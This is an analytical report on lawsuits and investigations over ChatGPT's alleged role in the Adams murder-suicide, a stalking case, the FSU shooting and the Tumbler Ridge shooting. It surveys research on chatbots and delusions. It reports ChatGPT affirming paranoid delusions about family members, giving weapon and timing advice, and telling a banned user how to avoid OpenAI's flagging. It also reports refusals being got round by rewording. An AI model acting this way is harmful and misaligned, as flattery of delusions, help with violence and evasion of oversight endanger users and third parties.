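Two lawsuits filed before James Gates's also claim that ChatGPT turned a seriously mentally ill user against someone close to them. One concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son killed her in August 2025. Jane Doe brought the other, which doesn't involve a death, after her former partner stalked her for months.

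Both plaintiffs say that the user became delusional and that ChatGPT connected his delusions to a real person.

### How a suspicion becomes a delusion

The best example is ChatGPT's response when Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, was disturbed by a blinking printer in her home office. According to the complaint described in Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, ChatGPT introduced the idea of a conspiracy, telling him that it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device and that his mother knew about it.

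Adams got angry when he switched the printer off. ChatGPT called her reaction "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset," Julie Jargon and Sam Kessler reported in the Wall Street Journal in August 2025. Most people would be annoyed by that. But once ChatGPT treated her annoyance as a sign of guilt, Adams could hardly do anything to clear herself, and even staying calm might have looked like a cover-up.

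Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint Doe's lawyers filed, describes something similar. It says that in July 2025 Doe urged her former partner to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional, and that a report ChatGPT wrote for him called her attempts to get him help "weaponized concern."

In theory, a chatbot can reinforce false beliefs even in a perfectly rational user. Kartik Chandra and colleagues (2026) modeled this mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. When the simulated user hints at a belief, the chatbot tends to reply with whatever supports it. The user treats the reply as ordinary evidence, becomes a little surer and says so, which gives the chatbot a stronger belief to agree with. Some simulated users became confident of something false even when the chatbot could state only true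 facts, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Telling the users about the sycophancy didn't eliminate the problem.

The model leaves out everyone else in the user's life. A real person can check a belief with a sister or a doctor, which is why the alleged turn against family members matters so much. Soelberg lived with his mother, an obvious person to ask about the printer.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

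Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, beat and strangled his mother at their home in Greenwich and then stabbed himself to death. Courthouse News reports that they died on 3 August 2025 and that police found the bodies two days later, after a neighbor asked for a welfare check. Other accounts give the date of death as 5 August, which is probably when the bodies were found.

His mental health began to decline about four years before he could have used ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. He had a marriage, two children and a long career until the decline began in 2018, according to *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*, a page by Hagens Berman, the law firm that represents his estate. He divorced and showed signs of unsafe drinking and suicidal behavior.

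First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman and twenty unidentified OpenAI employees and investors in San Francisco on 11 December 2025. This was the first wrongful-death suit over a chatbot to target Microsoft and the first to link a chatbot to a homicide, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). The estate accepts that Soelberg was already unstable, but argues that GPT-4o reached him "at the most dangerous possible moment," after OpenAI had instructed the model not to challenge false premises and to stay in conversations even when they involved imminent harm.

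The estate claims that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release knowing that OpenAI had cut the safety testing short. Microsoft declined to comment, according to WTOP's *Open AI, Microsoft face lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in Connecticut murder-suicide* (2025). The estate will need evidence that Microsoft had a real say in the release, since investing in OpenAI wouldn't by itself make Microsoft responsible for the design.

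#### What the published chats show

Most of the public evidence comes from several hours of YouTube videos that Soelberg posted, in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT. Collins and colleagues describe ChatGPT telling him that he wasn't mentally ill, that people were conspiring against him and that he had a divine purpose. It also affirmed his belief that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him with psychedelic drugs through his car's vents. He and the chatbot professed love for each other.

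Futurism's *Disturbing Messages Show ChatGPT Encouraging a Murder, Lawsuit Alleges* quotes another message from the complaints: "Erik, you're not crazy." A further message calls him "a designated high-level threat to the operation you uncovered." ChatGPT allegedly counted ten attempts on his life and congratulated him on surviving them.

Soelberg made the videos before there was a lawsuit, so in one respect they are better evidence than screenshots picked by a plaintiff's lawyers. But he also chose what to film. Because he thought he had a divine mission, he was likely to film replies that confirmed it and had little reason to film any that told him to see a doctor.

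The public chats contain no discussion of Soelberg killing his mother or himself. This is the biggest gap in the case, and some of the lawyers ignore it. Hagens Berman states that ChatGPT "convinced and encouraged" Soelberg to kill his mother. The chats released so far support the narrower claim that ChatGPT repeatedly told a delusional man his mother was plotting against him. That would still be serious, but a jury would have to decide for itself how he got from there to killing her.

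If he never wrote about violence, OpenAI's usual safeguards would have had little to detect. Software that scans for threats would have found messages in which he described himself as the victim. To identify the danger, it would have had to detect both the delusion and that it had come to involve someone in the same house.

The estate alleges that ChatGPT never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the chatbot had encouraged him to contact outside professionals, and the newspaper found that it had suggested he contact emergency services about the supposed poisoning. Both statements can be true. Advising someone to report a poisoning is sensible if one has happened, but it also treats a paranoid person's suspicion as worth reporting.

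#### The missing logs

Soelberg spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, so the videos probably show only a small part of those conversations. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. Yet OpenAI relied on Adam Raine's full chat history to defend itself against his parents' suit, which makes it hard to justify withholding Soelberg's from his family.

OpenAI may have a legal reason, because the account belonged to Soelberg and his mother's estate has no authority to consent on his behalf. That reason would be much weaker against a request from Soelberg's own estate, which is also suing.

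The February 2026 freeze on the California cases gave OpenAI more time. San Francisco Superior Court's terms required the parties to keep discussing their existing disputes over evidence but barred them from asking a judge to settle them. It isn't publicly known whether the estate has since received the logs.

OpenAI hasn't said much about the case. Its spokesperson Jason Deutrom called it "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said the company would review the filings. He also described work on recognizing distress and calming conversations down. The company said it now routes sensitive conversations to safer models, which could have helped Soelberg if the software had identified his conversations as sensitive. Links to crisis hotlines probably wouldn't have helped, because he didn't think he was the one with a problem.

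#### Two estates, two courts

The Adams case is now part of the coordinated litigation before Judge Ethan Schulman, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for her death. The estate of Soelberg, who killed Adams, filed a separate suit in federal court on 29 December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT caused both her death and his.

Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause this suit in April 2026. Hagens Berman's page lists the result as "Motion to Dismiss Denied," which readers could mistake for a ruling that the claims are valid. The case has since moved to Judge William Orrick and remains active.

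Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Seeborg tied the duty to warn to the risks OpenAI knew or should have known about. He wrote that the risk that Soelberg would hurt himself may differ from the risk that he would hurt his mother. Evidence that OpenAI knew about suicidal users would therefore not be enough for Adams's estate, which needs evidence that the company knew, or should have known, that a delusional user might attack somebody else.

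Unlike Gates, Adams's estate does not have to work out whether GPT-5 wrote some of the replies, because both deaths came before OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025.

### Jane Doe and the warnings to OpenAI

Doe's suit matters mainly because of what OpenAI allegedly knew. Her former partner, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. She alleges that GPT-4o called his work a breakthrough, told him powerful people were watching him and cited helicopters near his home as evidence. After she ended the relationship, he used ChatGPT to write dozens of psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Several purportedly followed a clinical citation style that doesn't exist.

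ChatGPT may not have agreed with him at first. In a July 2025 email to Doe, he wrote that it "used to tell me I was metabolically broken" and had changed its assessment after thousands of hours of his input. By then it was rating him "a level 10 in sanity." OpenAI could use the email to argue that he led the conversation. But people with delusions tend to be persistent, so a chatbot that gives in to persistence is least safe for them.

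The complaint sets out a series of occasions on which OpenAI could have acted:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI had | What it allegedly did |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | An automated flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" | Closed the account and rejected his appeal the same day |
| 29 August | The same account, after another review | Restored his access and apologized |
| 31 August | Emails from him, one with a link to a report naming Doe | Replied with advice about logging in |
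| 13 November | A notice from Doe naming him as her stalker | Called it serious the next day, then never contacted her again |

The reinstatement has drawn the most attention. Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer who isn't involved in the case, called it a decision by "a human being with full information," according to Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026). How much the reviewer knew is less certain. Doe's lawyers, Edelson PC, say the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when OpenAI restored it, but the reviewer may never have seen them. Doe knows the titles from a screenshot the user sent her almost four weeks later, around 25 September, and elsewhere in the complaint her lawyers cite the same titles as evidence that he got worse after the reinstatement.

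One of the titles, "fetal suffocation", may also be less sinister than it looks. Law professor Eugene Volokh suggests in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women starves their babies of oxygen. The complaint supports this reading, since the man's list of research files includes one on that subject. The title "violence list expansion" has no such innocent explanation so far.

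The weapons flag could have been a false alarm of the same kind. A classifier trained to detect chemical weapons might react to a huge amount of writing about aerosols and asphyxiation. This is a guess, but it would explain why a reviewer called the ban a mistake. The reviewer could have been right about the weapons and still have missed that the man was harassing his former partner.

Doe's notice of 13 November is much stronger evidence, because it identified the real danger. She gave the user's name and email address, described the reports and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. By the end of December he was leaving her voicemails threatening physical harm. He also had ChatGPT encode a message in Base64 and sent it to her family. The message said he had no evidence that she was alive.

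Police arrested him in January 2026. Prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and a court found him incompetent to stand trial. In April the court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility, and Doe sued the next day.

A ban in November would have made the reports harder to produce, though it wouldn't have stopped him from phoning her. The reports are the best part of her case. Robert Tauler, another outside lawyer, called the causation in her suit "very attenuated," which is a fair criticism of the claim that ChatGPT made the man ill. But she doesn't have to prove what made him ill for her claim about the reports, because ChatGPT wrote them and she says they humiliated her in front of people she knew. Mubasher considers this the most viable of her new legal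 theories.

Doe had no access to his chat logs when she sued, so her lawyers relied on the reports, his emails and his own descriptions of what ChatGPT had told him. They couldn't know from these how hard he had pushed for the answers he got. If OpenAI complied with the April order to hand over the logs, Doe's lawyers got within days the same kind of record that Adams's estate had been requesting since at least December.

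At the hearing on that order, OpenAI objected that blocking the man's account might violate his right to free speech. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Volokh shares the concern, partly because the man wasn't there to speak for himself. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by banning him voluntarily, since the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. Judge Harold Kahn's block on the account was to last only until another hearing on 6 May, Bloomberg Government reported.

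### What research says about chatbots and delusions

Plaintiffs in both cases have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the harm. Researchers began studying the question seriously in 2025. They now have a reasonable idea of how chatbots respond to delusional users, but know much less about how those responses affect people.

*Delusions by Design?* (2025), an early study of individual cases by Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London, examined 17 cases, mostly from press reports. Common themes were a spiritual awakening, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance with the chatbot. Soelberg's chats had all three. Because reporters look for dramatic stories, the study can't show how often such cases occur.

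*"You're Not Crazy"*, a case report by Joseph Pierre and colleagues (2025), describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. The chatbot encouraged her and told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been taking prescription stimulants and had gone without sleep, and either can contribute to psychosis. Her doctors had access to her chats, but they couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the stimulants and lack of sleep.

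Hospital records avoid some of the selection bias in press reports. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and reported in 2026 that 38 of them had used chatbots in ways that may have harmed their mental health. Worsening delusions were the most common problem. The true number could be far higher, because psychiatrists didn't routinely ask about chatbots, or lower, because a patient who is already becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot about it.

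*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues (2026), is the largest study of real conversations. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as conscious in 21.2% of their messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged or assisted them about a third of the time. That last figure is the most relevant to these lawsuits, but it is based on few messages. Because the study included only users who reported harm, it can't show how many people have similar conversations without being harmed.

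Simulations let researchers send the same delusional messages to several models and compare their replies. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in 16 scripted conversations of twelve turns each. Each reply was scored from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for amplifying it, and the average was 0.91. The models offered a safety intervention, such as a suggestion to seek help, in only about a third of the places where one was called for, and they did worse when the script hinted at a dangerous plan without stating it.

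*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots respond less safely to delusions as a conversation gets longer. The researchers gave five models different amounts of the same increasingly delusional chat history. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro responded dangerously, and they tended to get worse as the history grew. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became more cautious. This helps the plaintiffs a good deal, because it suggests that a safer design was possible. It doesn't show that OpenAI could have built one by the summer of 2025, since both of the safer models came out months after Soelberg's death.

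In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Futurism printed the share as 0.7%, although its total matches the smaller figure. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these people ChatGPT made ill. Roughly four people in a thousand have a psychotic disorder in any given year, and many of them presumably use ChatGPT. Daily Journal reported that OpenAI also said that, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it had cut the share of GPT-5 responses that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80%, as measured by its own tests.

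None of this can establish what Soelberg would have done without ChatGPT, because nobody can observe the same man in the same circumstances without it. Researchers can estimate chatbots' average effect by comparing groups, but they can't ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to months of flattery. Even a reliable average wouldn't show whether ChatGPT changed what Soelberg did. If chatbots doubled the risk of violence among delusional users, some of those who became violent would have done so anyway, and nobody could say for certain which ones.

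Soelberg's history of mental illness makes it harder to tell whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing. People with psychosis killed their parents long before chatbots existed, though the great majority of people with psychosis never seriously hurt anyone. OpenAI can argue that his illness explains the killing. The estate can reply that he had been ill for seven years without killing anyone, so something must have changed. But many things could have changed, including the course of his illness.

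The estate doesn't have to prove with certainty that ChatGPT contributed to the killing, or show that it was the only cause. The complete logs would help an expert assess its role, mainly by showing whether Soelberg or ChatGPT introduced each idea. If Soelberg was already convinced that his mother was spying on him when he first mentioned her, ChatGPT reinforced an existing delusion. If the chatbot was the first to accuse her, the estate's case is much stronger. Medical records and people who knew him could show whether he had feared her before he began using ChatGPT.

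### How the Gates case compares

Gates, like Adams's estate, alleges that false fears about a relative came first and danger to that relative followed. Some of the fears were also similar. Soelberg thought his mother was spying on him and had tried to poison him. Cheryl Gates allegedly thought her husband was spying on her, and told ChatGPT that he might try to poison her.

But Cheryl Gates's fears were far more plausible than Soelberg's. Husbands in failing marriages sometimes spy on their wives, but being drugged with psychedelics through car vents, as Soelberg feared, is extremely rare. A good chatbot should have doubted his story almost at once, and should have taken her fear seriously without treating it as proven. There is also no public evidence that she was psychotic. The research on delusions may therefore be of limited use to her husband. Experiments on how flattery affects ordinary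 quarrels are probably closer to what he describes.

Gates also alleges that ChatGPT gave practical help with planning, which is missing from Soelberg's published chats. He has logs to support this allegation, while Adams's estate sued with only the conversations her son had made public.

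## Lawsuits over attacks planned with ChatGPT and warnings not given

The main allegation in the lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 is also that ChatGPT gave practical help. The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 first alleged that OpenAI knew a user was dangerous and told nobody. Most plaintiffs now make both allegations, which require different evidence. The chats can show whether ChatGPT helped, but only OpenAI's internal records can show who at the company had read them and when.

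### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six around the student union in Tallahassee. The dead were Robert Morales, a campus dining coordinator, and Tiru Chabba, a regional vice president of the food service company Aramark. Police shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student. He has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). His trial has been postponed to June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*).

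The Tallahassee television station WCTV obtained Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT from a state attorney's office, according to Mother Jones (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore didn't control what became public, unlike Gates's lawyers, who chose the screenshots in his complaint.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says the logs contain advice about weapons, ammunition and when to find more people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). WCTV compared the logs with the police timeline and found that ChatGPT had explained how to operate a gun less than three minutes before the first victim was shot, and had offered to adapt the answer if the user had a different gun.

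The *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* of Elizabeth Mall, a wounded bystander, describes the months before that. Ikner allegedly used ChatGPT for homework, exercise plans and dating advice. He told it he was lonely and depressed and that others had bullied him. ChatGPT advised him to seek therapy, but by Mall's count it gave him a suicide hotline only twice, despite his many questions about suicide. In the last month he asked about past school shootings. He also uploaded photographs of his guns. On the day itself, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at his university.

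Like Joshi's case, Mall's depends on the questions taken together, and her lawyers say ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots." ChatGPT's memory gives them a good argument. If ChatGPT could use what Ikner had told it about himself to improve its dating advice, a jury may ask why it couldn't use the same information to detect that he was dangerous.

Showing that the answers made a difference is harder. Mall says the gun that ChatGPT had just explained failed to fire, so Ikner went back to his car for another. If so, the most shocking exchange in the logs may not have led to any injuries. The answer about crowds may not have mattered either, because a student who knew the campus could probably have guessed when the building was full. Mall's lawyers may do better to argue that months of agreeable conversation moved Ikner closer to violence, but that is much harder to prove than a single answer.

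Vandana Joshi, Chabba's widow, argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate. "OpenAI knew this would happen," she said when she sued in May 2026. She may be right about users in general, but that doesn't mean OpenAI knew about Ikner. Madison Askins, another wounded bystander, filed her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* on 14 July, the same day as Mall and in almost the same words. Another survivor sued in August, so OpenAI faces at least four cases over the shooting. Mall's and Askins's case numbers include different judges' initials, so two judges in the same courthouse could disagree about the two complaints.

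OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and hadn't encouraged anything illegal. It had said much the same in January 2025, after a man who had used ChatGPT blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas. That time it added that ChatGPT had warned the user against harmful or illegal activities. OpenAI mentioned no such warnings in its statement about Florida, possibly because ChatGPT hadn't given any.

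The reply doesn't address what OpenAI knew. In a separate statement, OpenAI said it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, then found an account it believed to be the suspect's and passed the information to police. This suggests that nobody at the company had connected the account with a threat beforehand, though it doesn't rule out that an automated system flagged it and no one followed up. The Florida plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI should have known about Ikner, but the public evidence doesn't yet show that it did.

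### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI in early April 2026, after the release of the chats. WPTV reported that it covered child protection and national security as well as the shooting. On 21 April he opened a criminal investigation. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder."

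That sentence has been widely repeated, and Mall's complaint opens with it, but it gives the state little legal help. Uthmeier relies on Florida's rules on aiding and abetting, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026). Under those rules, a helper is guilty only if he meant the crime to happen. ChatGPT can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would need to prove that OpenAI or someone who works there had that intent, and nothing made public comes close to showing it. Manslaughter by culpable negligence wouldn't require intent, but prosecutors would still have to prove a reckless disregard for human life, which takes far more than showing that a safety filter was badly designed.

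The state's requests suggest it is looking for individual decision-makers. It asked for organizational charts and lists of ChatGPT employees as of 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and the day of the shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. OpenAI released GPT-4o between the first two dates, so investigators may want to know who was responsible for safety before and after the launch. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reported that the state also subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on training its models to handle threats, and that Uthmeier said he was considering whether the corporation itself could be criminally liable.

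*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the investigation was still open in early September. There are no reports of charges against OpenAI. Even without charges, the documents could help the plaintiffs if the state makes them public, as it did with Ikner's chats.

### What OpenAI did about the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot and killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then went to her former school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

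OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account eight months earlier, in June 2025, over several days of conversations about gun violence. The system sent the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees knew of the conversations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Radio Big Boy (2026).

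The employees disagreed about whether to alert Canadian police, and company leaders decided against it because they judged that the case didn't meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI closed the account and took no further action, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) also reported. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by sending the user to another chatbot.

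She opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it found only after the attack, when her name became public. Unless the company had connected the two accounts, anyone reviewing the second would not have known that colleagues had already debated calling the police about her.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days after the shooting, about a week before the press revealed the ban. An RCMP spokesman confirmed that the company had reached out "after the incident," according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a bulletin on a Maryland state website. It counts in OpenAI's favor that it went to the police before the ban became public, although this was too late to protect the victims.

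OpenAI probably loosened its reporting criteria before the shooting, so Van Rootselaar's old chats may have met the new criteria while she was still alive. O'Leary doesn't say whether anyone reviewed the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Reviewing them could have been a large job, but much smaller than monitoring every user, since OpenAI had already identified them.

The timing could also matter in court. Federal and California courts bar plaintiffs from using safety fixes made after an injury to prove negligence, but the rule doesn't cover earlier changes. If OpenAI adopted the new criteria before 10 February, the plaintiffs can argue to a jury that it should have applied them to her.

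### Who decided not to call the police

OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagree about who decided not to tell the RCMP. Complaints filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, heads that team.

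Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. In the remarks NPR quoted, he didn't deny that investigators had recommended a report, and he didn't say who made the final decision. His denial is specific enough that internal emails should be able to prove or disprove it.

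One complaint makes the allegation about Lehane "on information and belief," which means the lawyers think it is true but don't claim direct proof. They also say the decision might have come from someone below him. British Columbia alleges instead, in its own lawsuit, that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

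Which executive said no matters little for an ordinary negligence claim, because OpenAI is responsible for all of them. It matters much more for punitive damages, which a company in California generally pays only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it. Motive matters too. Executives who honestly misjudged a difficult case might have been careless, but keeping quiet to avoid bad publicity would look far worse, which is probably why the lawyers emphasize Lehane.

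### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

OpenAI faces 37 lawsuits from victims and witnesses, and one from the province. All are in federal court in San Francisco, so they are separate from the coordinated state cases that Gates may join.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiffs | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| April | Families of seven people killed or injured | OpenAI failed to warn police and aided and abetted the shooting |
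| 2 September | Thirty people who were at the school | The same, and public relations officials overrode the safety team |
| 21 September | The province of British Columbia | A warning could have prevented the attack and its cost to the public |

The April plaintiffs include the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who suffered catastrophic injuries. The April complaints allege that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning an attack and, after an internal debate, "made the conscious decision not to warn authorities." The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the September plaintiffs repeat the phrase.

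OpenAI has admitted less than that. It says its staff saw violent conversations but no credible and imminent plan. The difference matters for the aiding-and-abetting claim because California law requires the helper to have actually known about the specific wrong. Staff could have known that a teenager wrote about gun violence without knowing that she would attack her old school. The plaintiffs have an easier task on negligence, where they can argue that what the reviewers read should have been enough.

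Many of the September plaintiffs are students and teachers who were present during the attack (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Any who weren't physically hurt share a problem with James Gates. California mostly limits recovery for the shock of seeing someone else injured to close relatives of the victim. A teacher who saw a student shot would probably have to argue that she was in danger herself, which seems a reasonable argument in a school under attack.

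The judge may have to decide whether California or British Columbia law applies. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978, so the choice could be worth a lot of money to both sides.

The province wants OpenAI to pay toward a replacement school, mental health care and other costs. It also seeks an order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. American courts have often refused to let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services from a wrongdoer. OpenAI will probably argue that the same limit applies here, although demolishing and replacing a school is hardly an ordinary cost.

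British Columbia sued without having seen the chats. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share them. OpenAI had already given the second account to the RCMP.

OpenAI has been more apologetic about Tumbler Ridge than about any of the other cases. In April Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. Turki (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient." OpenAI also said it had a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools for violence and had strengthened its safeguards. It did not concede in any of these statements that the law required it to alert the police.

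### The chats published in September

Until the autumn, the public argument about Tumbler Ridge was almost entirely about OpenAI's silence, because nobody outside the company and the police had described the chats in detail. On 24 September 2026 Mother Jones published an article by its national affairs editor, Mark Follman, who said he had reviewed "significant portions" of the history of both ChatGPT accounts.

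Follman describes months of violent fantasies, discussion of weapons, and talk of becoming notorious. Van Rootselaar allegedly used her second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. ChatGPT explained why OpenAI's system had flagged her and suggested how to avoid another flag, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but she got around this by repeating or rewording them. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about school shootings.

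If Follman's account is accurate, it adds an allegation of practical help to a case that was mainly about a warning not given. The advice on avoiding flags may hurt OpenAI most, because the public-sources defense is much less convincing for advice on evading the company's own monitoring, given to someone who had just said OpenAI had banned her.

Follman's reporting has some limits. The Brandon Sun's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out that he doesn't disclose his sources, and he saw only portions of the chats. The parent company of Mother Jones is also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, a conflict of interest that the magazine discloses. But OpenAI has both accounts and could easily have said that the quotations were false. It declined to answer his questions, including whether its system ever flagged the second account.

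The answer to that question could change the case. OpenAI says it didn't know that Van Rootselaar was behind the second account, which leaves open whether its system flagged the conversations. If it did, OpenAI had another chance to act, perhaps much closer to the attack. If it didn't, the software missed months of violent material similar to what had led to the first ban, possibly because ChatGPT had told her how to avoid detection.

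### Whether a report would have prevented the shooting

The plaintiffs also have to show that a report in June 2025 would probably have changed what happened in February 2026. The RCMP already knew about Van Rootselaar. Officers had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. Police also once took guns from the house and later returned them, though authorities said those weren't the guns she used. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily.

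OpenAI can argue that police had stronger warnings than a set of chats and still didn't stop her. The plaintiffs can answer that the chats might have made the difference because of this history. An OpenAI reviewer saw a seemingly anonymous user writing about violence, while police could have connected the same words to a fire, a hospital stay and guns in the house. Specialists in preventing such attacks try to combine warnings because each person who notices something usually knows only some of the facts. Nobody can say how much the RCMP would have done in June, or whether the effect would have lasted until February.

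The eight-month gap helps OpenAI in that its staff were right, in the ordinary sense of the word, when they decided in June that an attack wasn't imminent. But the gap is a better argument for changing the imminence test than for praising the decision, because under that test the company waits until an attack is close, and a user is easier to stop eight months before an attack than three minutes before.

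Reviewers also see cases that don't end in violence. The Wall Street Journal reported on a Texas teenager who spent hours with ChatGPT imagining an attack on his school. OpenAI's leaders chose not to report him either, and he isn't known to have hurt anyone, according to Mother Jones (2026). Such cases get much less attention than Tumbler Ridge, so the decision whether to report a user can look easier in hindsight than it was. But a visit from someone trained in threat assessment, unlike one from armed police, might have helped him too.

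No friend, teacher or stranger can see a chatbot conversation and raise the alarm, as they could with a public social media post. That leaves OpenAI as the only possible source of a warning for most accounts, and there may be no source for accounts that employers provide. A person in the industry told Mother Jones that AI companies usually look at business users' chats only in exceptional circumstances, and OpenAI has more than nine million users on business plans.

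Canadian officials promised to require technology companies to report threats. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also wants the law to require it. With such a law, courts would not have to create a duty to warn themselves, but legislators would have the same trouble defining a credible threat.

### How often chatbots help users who voice violent intent

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test whether Florida and Tumbler Ridge were unusual failures. The researchers posed as teenagers planning violence in conversations with ten chatbots. They included hints of a motive in their prompts, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of "incels," an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. They then asked practical questions and recorded whether the chatbot helped.

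They collected 720 responses across nine scenarios. The chatbots gave usable help in 75.8% of responses and refused outright in 18.9%, according to AI Productivity's *Study*, a short summary of the results. Eight of the ten chatbots helped more than half the time. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. Only Claude consistently tried to talk users out of violence, doing so in 76% of its responses.

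These figures support the plaintiffs' claim that chatbots often fail to connect a worrying remark with the practical question that follows it. The gap between the chatbots also suggests that a company can do better if it tries. But the test defines "help" broadly. ChatGPT's alleged failures included providing a campus map, which universities give to visitors. The results also can't show how well any chatbot separates dangerous users from harmless ones, because a chatbot that refused every question about a school would get a perfect score.

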